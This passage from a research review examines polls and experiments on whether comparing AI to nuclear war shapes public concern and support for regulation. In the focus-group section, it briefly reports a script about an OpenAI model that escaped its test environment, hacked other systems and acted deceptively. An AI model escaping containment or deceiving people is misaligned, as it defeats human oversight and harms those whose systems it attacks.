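The highest figures come from another Harvard event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to a talk on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed the survey both before and after. The share who agreed with the CAIS sentence rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent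 disaster, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so the 93% is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about extinction was 5%. The audience survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, though their responses were anonymous. The rise still suggests that an hour of argument can shift the views of people who already lean one way, and newcomers shifted most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it.

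The nuclear comparison cannot explain any of this variation, because all these audiences read the same sentence mentioning nuclear war, and agreement ranged from 40% to 96%. The 11-point gap between the two American polls of 2023 is also larger than most of the effects researchers found when they varied metaphors for crime. Anyone who compared a poll that mentioned nuclear war with a different pollster's poll that did not could easily mistake a difference between pollsters for an effect of the comparison.

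### Rating the two dangers separately

Other surveys have asked about AI and nuclear weapons as separate dangers, and they show that people mostly would not group the two unprompted.

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, 2,000 American adults each rated five global dangers from a list of fifteen. They estimated how likely each was over the next ten years and how bad it would be, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). On average they gave weapons of mass destruction a 49% likelihood and "harmful consequences of AI" 45%. On severity, weapons of mass destruction scored 3.04, the highest of the fifteen, and AI scored 2.29, higher only than failure to address climate change. Respondents thus thought the two dangers about equally likely but expected AI to do much less damage. Saying that AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons contradicts that second judgment. The wording may have exaggerated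 the gap, however, because "harmful consequences" could include a biased hiring program, while "weapons of mass destruction" suggests only large-scale harm.

Later polls asked specifically about extinction, and their results depend heavily on how people were allowed to answer. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans chose up to three likely causes from a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to fill in instead of a list.

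| How people answered | Who answered | AI | Nuclear war or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated their concern about each of nine causes | US, April 2023 (YouGov) | 46% | 66% |
| Chose up to three causes from a list | US, August 2025 (YouGov) | 16% | 55% |
| Wrote down three causes without a list | Britain, summer 2024 (Rethink Priorities) | 9% | 42% |
| Chose the single most likely cause | US, 2023 | 4% | 42% |

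When polls let people express concern about every risk, respondents were about 1.4 times as likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons as about AI. When polls made people name one cause, respondents chose nuclear war ten times as often as AI. The polls also differ in country and date, but the pattern makes sense because many people think AI could be a danger to humanity and few rank it first. That also helps explain how 59% of Americans could agree with the CAIS sentence, which lets people endorse concern about AI, pandemics and nuclear war without choosing among them.

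The British figure of 9% may depend on how the question was asked. When YouGov offered Britons a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people would not think of extinction from AI themselves but find it plausible once somebody mentions it, and that others do think of it but fear looking silly. Putting AI on a list makes it a respectable answer. The CAIS sentence may have a similar effect, since it puts AI beside two dangers that people already take seriously. If so, the nuclear comparison could raise stated concern without changing what people privately believe.

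Public concern about nuclear war can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which affects what a comparison between the two means. YouGov found that 43% of Britons chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction in January 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, the share rose to 61%, while the figures for all other causes barely changed. Calling AI "as serious as nuclear war" was therefore a stronger claim to a British reader in the spring of 2022 than in January.

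The share of Britons who chose AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023. YouGov (2023) linked the recent jump to ChatGPT and to headlines about warnings such as the CAIS statement. This is the closest the polls come to showing that the statement itself changed opinion, but the evidence is weak because ChatGPT was spreading at the same time.

In the United States, concern rose during 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and has since become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. By September 2026, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could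 threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Quinnipiac's question did not mention nuclear war, so most Americans can worry about AI without the comparison. This leaves the comparison less room to raise concern than it had in 2023.

Americans still worry about nuclear war. In a late 2025 YouGov poll, 46% thought their country was likely to be in one within ten years. But recent polls seldom ask people to rate nuclear war and AI on the same scale. In a July 2026 poll (YouGov, 2026), 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 85% were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons. One question was about speed and the other about a particular country, so the percentages can't be used to tell which danger worries people more.

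### Why the sentence cannot isolate the nuclear comparison

People who agree or disagree with the CAIS sentence may be reacting to any of several parts of it. One is the risk of extinction, which 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected outright. Another is the call for a global priority, which some people will resist because they dislike international projects of any kind. The sentence also mentions nuclear war and pandemics, and by June 2023 Americans had spent three years arguing about a pandemic. People also read the word "alongside" differently. Some respondents had probably seen the news that famous scientists had signed the statement, and answered partly because of that.

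These influences can cancel out. If mentioning nuclear war led ten people in a hundred to take AI more seriously and so agree, and another ten to find the claim absurd and so disagree, the published result would be the same as if the comparison had affected nobody. Asking people for their reasons doesn't solve the problem because, as Rethink Priorities points out, they may make up an explanation afterward. The crime experiments gave reason to expect this, since hardly any students named the metaphor as an influence on their answers.

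In April 2023, YouGov accidentally came close to testing whether listing AI with nuclear weapons changes how concerned people are about AI. It first asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, without asking about any other cause, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Later that month it asked about AI together with nuclear weapons and seven other causes, and again 46% were concerned. At first sight, the list made no difference.

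But YouGov had also changed several other things. In the earlier poll, before the question about concern over AI, people had answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause in AI development, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov moved or dropped these questions because it worried that they had made people more negative. It also began the new poll by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, and skipped the question about concern over AI for people who thought it impossible for AI to end the human race. The two polls could therefore have agreed because the old questions and the list of other dangers raised concern by similar amounts, or because neither had any effect.

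### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no large randomised study that varies only the nuclear comparison seems to exist. In 2023, Rethink Priorities suggested a similar study, which would test messages about AI with and without references to extinction or to other priorities. Researchers have since run experiments with other kinds of warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least, but it varied the subject of the warning and not what AI was compared with.

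The experiment would be simple to run. Each respondent would read one of four versions of the CAIS sentence, chosen at random. The first would stop after "global priority". The second would add the words about other societal-scale risks but give only nuclear war as an example, and the third would give only pandemics. The fourth would be the original, which gives both. A fair test needs a grave danger other than nuclear war, and the third version supplies one. Including the original would allow comparison with the surveys that have already used it.

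If researchers only ask people whether they agree with the version they read, the four groups will be answering four different questions. As Rethink Priorities cautioned, somebody who rejects "alongside nuclear war" might be just as worried about AI as somebody who accepts the plain version. So researchers should also ask all four groups identical questions that do not mention nuclear weapons, such as how likely they think a catastrophe from AI is, how worried they are, and whether governments should treat it as urgent. Questions about trust in the people who made the statement would help too, since a comparison that sounds exaggerated may reduce trust in them more than it weakens the message.

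Researchers would record people's views of AI some days before showing them the sentence, because asking just beforehand would draw attention to the subject and might weaken any effect the sentence has.

The number of people depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to catch. Suppose 59% of those who read one version, and 54% of those who read another, then say that governments should treat AI as urgent. (The 59% is Rethink Priorities' figure for agreement with the original sentence, used here as a plausible starting point for a question on the same subject.) The usual formula gives the number needed in each group:

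n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.54 × 0.46) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,540

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, which is reporting a difference when the two versions have the same effect, at 5%. The 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap if there is one, which statisticians call 80% power. The products in the second bracket measure how much answers vary within each group, and 0.05 is the gap itself. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps require much larger samples. A ten-point gap needs about 390 people per group, and a three-point gap about 4,260.

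Four groups of 1,540 make 6,160 people, which is more than a normal poll has but feasible, since YouGov's first poll of April 2023 had 20,810. If YouGov had split those people among the four versions, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of under three points. Rethink Priorities could have detected a gap of about six points by giving half of its 2,407 respondents the plain version.

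An experiment would need more people if its answers were weighted or if it compared subgroups. Pollsters usually weight their answers, counting some people more heavily to make up for groups that are scarce in the sample, and this makes the results less precise. YouGov's 2025 poll of 1,128 people has a margin of error of 3.8 points, about the same as an unweighted poll of 665 people. If an experiment lost precision at the same rate, each group would need about 2,600 people. Testing whether the comparison affects, say, Republicans and Democrats differently would take even more people. Detecting a five-point difference between the parties in the size of the effect would take roughly four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect overall.

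Small tests can also hide a real effect. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it quoted the fears of technology leaders and 60% when it added their critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But with about 330 people per wording, the four-point gap between 57% and 61% has a margin of error of more than seven points either way, so quoting the fears could have raised support by ten points or had no effect.

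In the nuclear experiment, people who read about nuclear war might end up more worried than those who read the plain version, but no more worried than those who read about pandemics. Mentioning any grave danger would then be enough to raise concern, and speakers who want that effect would have no special reason to mention the bomb. If only the nuclear version raised concern, that would be the first direct evidence for the kind of influence that critics of the comparison assume. If people agreed less with the nuclear version but were as worried about AI as everyone else, that would mean the critics among Rethink Priorities' respondents were objecting to a ranking, and that the comparison makes the statement less popular without making the danger seem smaller.

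A pollster would have to ask all four versions at the same time, because answers can change within days. YouGov's question about a pause, which mentioned technology leaders' fears, drew 69% support in its first poll of April 2023 and 61% in the second, a few days later. If a pollster had asked Britons the plain version in January 2022 and the nuclear version that March, the invasion of Ukraine in between could have changed the answers.

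## Experiments with other warnings and metaphors about AI

Researchers have not yet isolated the effect of comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but they have tested other messages about AI. In these experiments, Americans were told that AI could end humanity, that the United States must stay ahead of China, or that AI repeats society's prejudices like an echo. They were then asked for their views on AI and what governments should do about it. A warning of human extinction is about as grave as any comparison between the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, and a message about staying ahead of China resembles a comparison to the nuclear arms race. The effects of these messages therefore give a rough idea of how much a nuclear comparison could change public opinion.

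### One sentence about the end of humanity

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested two opposing sentences on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. About a quarter then read the social progress frame, in which some people say AI can make us safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another quarter read the Pandora's box frame, in which AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Participants rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

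People who read about social progress averaged 2.59, people who read the warning averaged 2.41, and people who read neither averaged 2.50. The gap between the two messages was statistically significant but small, at 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Neither group that read a message differed significantly from the group that read none.

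The warning may still have had an effect. Support was 0.09 points lower with the warning, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and an experiment with fewer than 500 people per group would usually miss an effect of that size. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 1,700 people per group. The result does show that a single sentence about the end of humanity did not change opinion much, at least in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. A one-sentence nuclear comparison might not change it any more, though it would give readers something familiar to picture.

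The experiment also tested pictures. Participants saw the sentences with no image or with images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two humanlike robots, or villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The images had no effect on their own, but they changed how people responded to the sentences. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who read about progress and saw the voice assistants to 2.22 among people who read the warning and saw the film villains. A picture may strengthen a message that it matches. If so, a mushroom cloud would add more to a speech that likens AI to the bomb than to a general speech about AI. The gap of about half a point probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups with only about 120 people in each.

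### Fear and hope

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna tested whole articles instead of single sentences. She shared the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Her 1,200 American participants read one of three articles or, in a control group, none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

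Participants then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised ratings the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Of those who read the fear article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. But readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which offset some of its effect.

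Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, which is a form of licensing. All three articles raised support for such an agency. The hope article raised it most, but the differences were not statistically significant. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

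Her analysis suggests why the fear article did not do better at raising support for regulation. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support an agency, but so were people who thought regulation would work, and the hope article encouraged that belief more. This explanation is less certain than the results themselves, because Johanna randomly assigned the articles but could not randomly assign feelings or beliefs. For example, someone who already trusted the government might both expect regulation to work and want more of it.

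A severity comparison resembles the fear article, since both describe how bad things could get. An institutional comparison is more like the hope article, because a call for "an IAEA for AI" implies that governments have managed a dangerous technology before and could do so again. Based on Johanna's results, comparing AI to the bomb should do more to raise perceived risk and support for a pause, while pointing to the IAEA might do as much or more to raise support for a regulator.

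The evidence for that prediction is weak. If Johanna divided participants equally, each group had only about 300 people. She also used one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She urges caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

### Distant dangers and real incidents

Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the least mobilising of their warnings, but they compared the warnings only with one another and had no control group. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages to learn which would lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling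 of four randomly chosen messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk ranked last overall but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. Because respondents had to choose between warnings, a low rank means only that other warnings appealed to them more. The messages about existential risk might still have worried people more than no message.

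Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers say they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies shape reactions to messages about AI.

They also discuss the objection that nuclear war is an existential danger too, yet people campaigned against it. They say that *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear war, affected both public opinion and policy. They argue that nuclear war was never as abstract as an AI takeover, because people had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people alive in 1983 remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

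If they are right, a nuclear comparison might help where a bare warning of extinction fails, by making the danger of AI more concrete. It would presumably work best on people who grew up with the threat of nuclear war. The messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed to the oldest respondents, which fits this idea, but those messages were presumably about what people might do with AI, not what AI resembles.

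Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that describing something AI has already done may be another way to make an AI catastrophe seem real. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes sessions in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened to it. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to argue for AI safety rules. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

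For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. The firm calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

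These sessions are weaker evidence than an experiment. Engagious does not say that it assigned people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds. For example, it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the dangers could sound like Hollywood. The difference between the rounds could be partly due to these changes, or to different participants.

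Still, the focus groups give reason to doubt that a comparison will persuade everyone just because famous people make it. Conservatives in the July sessions were unmoved by executives like those who signed the extinction statement. Hiroshima was a real disaster, but it involved a different technology, so a sceptical listener can accept everything a speaker says about it and still doubt that AI is dangerous, which is harder to do with an incident that involved AI.

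### Messages about a race with China

A 2018 experiment comes closest to testing an arms race comparison. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had YouGov show messages about an AI arms race to the same 2,000 American adults who rated AI and weapons of mass destruction as global risks. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations.

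One group read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

- The first article urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official from the National Security Council.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave a similar warning about war, and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

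Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe call this reduction slight in their summary but put it at 27% in their main text, so its size is unclear. Neither the article about staying ahead of China nor the one quoting Hawking changed either opinion, even though the Hawking article contained much the same warning as the Musk one. The difference may come from the two men's reputations, from the rest of the wording, or from chance.

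Every participant in the experiment, including those in the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows only the effect of further messages, not the effect of calling AI development an arms race. The article about staying ahead of China may have failed because its readers had just learned about the race and needed no further reason to want to win it. A proper test would give some people the same facts about American and Chinese spending without the phrase "arms race".

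Zhang and Dafoe also found that support for military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation. Many people did not see the two as alternatives, though those who read the article quoting Musk were more likely to do so. Much of the public may likewise see no contradiction between calling for a new Manhattan Project and warning about an arms race, so comparing AI development to an arms race could raise support for spending without lowering support for a treaty.

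In a separate question, some respondents to the 2018 survey rated how important it was to prevent a US-China AI arms race, after reading that such a race could lead to "a rapid, automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons". This phrase describes something that AI might cause and does not liken AI to a nuclear weapon. Zhang and Dafoe had no version of the question without the phrase, so its effect is unknown.

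In the 2026 focus groups, Engagious found conservatives more worried than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also objected that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would make China restrain itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups cannot show how common this view is, but it suggests that fear of a rival can make people want international control of AI as well as more spending on it.

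### Metaphors that researchers have tested

Much of the experimental work on metaphors for AI comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants either read a short paragraph about AI or went straight to the questions. The researchers chose metaphors to help people understand that AI can reproduce society's biases. Some paragraphs described AI as echoing or amplifying bias, while others likened it to mining or to a machine that shreds data and tapes the pieces back together. In separate interviews the researchers tried out steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game, but none of the study's metaphors involved a weapon.

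The effects were modest. Compared with people who read nothing, those who read that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful agreed 6.5% more strongly that biased generative AI causes harm. When the paragraph used the echo metaphor without mentioning power, the increase was only 1.75%, too small to distinguish from chance. People who read a paragraph describing AI as amplifying bias agreed about 4% less strongly that AI is unbiased. They also agreed 3.6% more strongly that biased AI causes harm, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

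Even these figures probably overstate the metaphors' effect. The paragraphs stated that AI can be biased and cause harm, and the control group read nothing, so part of the effect must come from those plain statements. The two echo paragraphs differed mainly in whether they mentioned power, which suggests that the claim about power mattered more than the metaphor. Like the early crime experiments, these experiments had no text that made the same points without a metaphor.

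The FrameWorks Institute also recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it lacks human awareness. In focus groups and interviews, this description calmed people who had said AI might one day take over. They began to talk about AI as a technology that humans control, which FrameWorks regards as correcting a misconception. The evidence is mostly qualitative. The focus groups had 36 participants in total, and a pilot survey of 250 people compared their answers before and after reading a definition, without a control group.

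A nuclear comparison pushes people the other way, so a campaigner who uses both messages may weaken each of them. But a calming description is not necessarily more accurate. Whether AI is conscious has little bearing on whether it can cause a disaster, and people can doubt that the OpenAI model in the Engagious script was aware of anything and still be alarmed that it hacked other systems.

### Metaphors that people choose for themselves

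Researchers can also ask people for their own comparisons, rather than supply one and measure its effect. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After they removed unsuitable answers, including some that people may have written with a chatbot, 11,790 answers remained.

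Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers then combined the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). A few people used more ominous metaphors, such as a god or a thief, and the robot category included the Terminator. None of the 20 was a nuclear reactor, a bomb or any other weapon.

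The smallest of the 20 clusters, the thief, contained only 57 answers, or 0.5%, so if many people had spontaneously compared AI to nuclear weapons, those answers would probably have formed a cluster too. Some people may still have made the comparison, either in the tenth of answers that fitted no cluster or in a broad cluster, such as the one that described AI as a force shaping the future. The question also asked how AI works, which a comparison to nuclear weapons does little to explain. If it had asked what AI's dangers are like, more people might have mentioned nuclear weapons, as one of Rethink Priorities' respondents did.

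Over the period, people became more likely to describe AI as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to describe it as a computer or search engine. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score how warm and how human each metaphor made AI seem. The warmth score rose by 41% and the humanness score by 34%. Someone who thinks of AI as a helpful assistant may find a comparison with nuclear weapons far-fetched, or may be more shaken by it than someone who was already worried.

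The metaphors people used for AI were also related to how much they trusted it. Age, sex, race and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, raised this to 21%. But these results can't show that the metaphors caused the trust or distrust, since people who already distrust AI have reason to call it a thief.

In the 2026 focus groups, participants who heard about the escaped OpenAI model mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*, among others. The script had invited such examples by referring to Hollywood. Still, all the examples that Engagious lists come from fiction, and none from the history of nuclear weapons.

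### Worry, policy, time and rival messages

Several of these studies suggest that it is easier to change how people see AI than to change the policies they want. Johanna's fear article raised perceived risk more than the others but did not clearly win more support for a regulator. FrameWorks measured support for policies such as independent audits and a federal department for AI, but published effects only on people's understanding of AI. In the Engagious sessions, participants backed six specific measures, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

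One reason may be that support for regulation was already high. In the 2018 survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI, robots or both needed careful management, with no detectable difference by which of these the question mentioned. That left few people for a message to persuade. Perceived risk has more room to rise, as does support for drastic measures such as a pause, which the fear article increased the most. If this pattern holds, a severity comparison would mainly affect opinion on whether to halt AI development, and would have less effect on whether people want it regulated at all.

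Because these effects are small, the missing experiment would probably need more than 1,540 people per version. With that number it could detect an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly the shift in opinion that the entire Pandora's box sentence produced. The words "nuclear war" are only part of a warning, so their separate effect may well be smaller. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 6,300 people per version.

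All the experiments described here measured opinion in the same sitting as the message, so they can't show whether any effect lasted. Attention does seem to fade. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared, but were still rare compared with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when such suicides were widely reported. However, search data measure people's curiosity rather than their beliefs.

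Reading a single message in an experiment also differs from hearing the nuclear comparison in public life, where people may have heard it many times since 2023. Repetition could produce an effect that one reading would not. It could also have changed people's views already, and an experiment run now would then find little effect because the control group would have heard the comparison too. Bingaman and colleagues called for research on repeated messages and on how long effects last.

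Outside experiments, people also hear opposing messages about AI. In the Bingaman experiment, people who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the 2.50 average of those who read neither. The mixed article in Johanna's study likewise raised perceived risk less than the fear article did, but more than the hope article. People who hear AI compared to both nuclear weapons and electricity may therefore end up about as worried as before.

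Opposing messages have to be believable to have this effect. Engagious also tested a script that promised AI would bring rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and participants doubted many of its claims. Doubts about credibility also hurt Johanna's fear article. People could also doubt the nuclear comparison, so an experiment on it should include a version with a rebuttal. For example, participants could read that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, followed by a reply that only a few governments have the bomb while hundreds of millions of people use AI every day.

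## Which regulators and rules the public prefers and trusts

Most people already have an opinion about regulating AI when they hear it compared to nuclear weapons, and the comparison can only strengthen or weaken that opinion. Surveys in 2025 and 2026 found large majorities in favour of regulating AI but much less agreement about who should do it.

### A choice between proposals in seven countries

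Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment that never mentioned nuclear weapons. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they were meant to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Participants picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

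Safety mattered most to people, who were 12.5 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. Government rules had an advantage of only 2.9 points over company rules, as did international rules over national ones. These figures slightly understate the preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Where the aims differed, about 61% of choices must have gone to safety. The same calculation gives about 53% for both government rules and international rules.

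People may not hold the two weaker preferences very firmly. They picked whichever proposal appeared first 55.8% of the time, so the order made more difference than who would write the rules. The features appeared in random positions, so this habit doesn't distort the results. About 39% of participants also failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them made the estimated preferences slightly stronger.

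The results differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. For each heading, the table gives the first option's lead over the second in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
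| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an international agency for AI would achieve little without those two countries.

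The questions about warfare are the closest to nuclear weapons. Before answering them, participants read that AI can identify and attack targets, and that some people worry about arms races and the laws of war. Across the seven countries, international rules had a 5.0-point advantage for warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. A nuclear comparison might raise support for international rules by making people think of AI as a weapon. But even on warfare, Americans had no significant preference for international rules, and Chinese respondents strongly preferred national ones.

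Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government rules was 8.6 points stronger. Most officials and lawmakers belong to the first group, so comparing AI to nuclear weapons could affect them differently from the wider public.

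The experiment can't show whether people would like an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the IAEA, because no proposal mentioned licences or inspections. Safety was the purpose of a rule, not a way of enforcing it, so someone who picked safety every time might still dislike a regulator that could block a new model.

### Standards, bans and tests before release

American polls have asked about more specific rules, though advocacy groups paid for many of these polls. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which had commissioned the 2023 poll on the extinction statement, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The ban would have stopped companies from building anything more powerful than existing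 systems until research showed that it would be safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Support for a ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. Many of those who chose it over no regulation probably wanted some control and had no milder option. The wording also favoured the standards. Voters read that standards would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from escaping human control, but read no argument for leaving AI unregulated.

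*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults. The survey presented arguments for and against each policy, which experts from both sides had reviewed. One proposal would have required AI programs that make important decisions about people, for instance in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, but 79% supported the test, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The test is a form of licensing, and the survey found this support without mentioning nuclear power.

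Other polls have compared AI regulation to the regulation of medicines, which companies also need approval to sell. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In the resulting report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and about the same share wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". Because that phrase describes the rule as well as making the comparison, people who liked the idea of extensive testing could agree without thinking about medicines.

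Comparing AI with medicines made no visible difference to voters' support for safety review in the AI Policy Institute's polling. When voters read that some officials wanted a review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", 68% chose a formal safety review and 20% chose light-touch oversight. When a question left out medicines and asked whether government should focus on safety review or on helping companies develop AI quickly, 69% chose safety review and 19% chose helping companies. In another question, 65% said review should be required rather than voluntary. This is only a rough test of the comparison's effect, because the questions differed in other ways too and the same people answered all of them.

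University researchers who asked people to choose between strict and minimal regulation found less support for strict regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Sponsorship by advocacy groups, which have an interest in high numbers, can't be the whole explanation for the difference, since the Maryland researchers found 79% support for a test before use. The details of the question seem to matter at least as much as who sponsored the survey.

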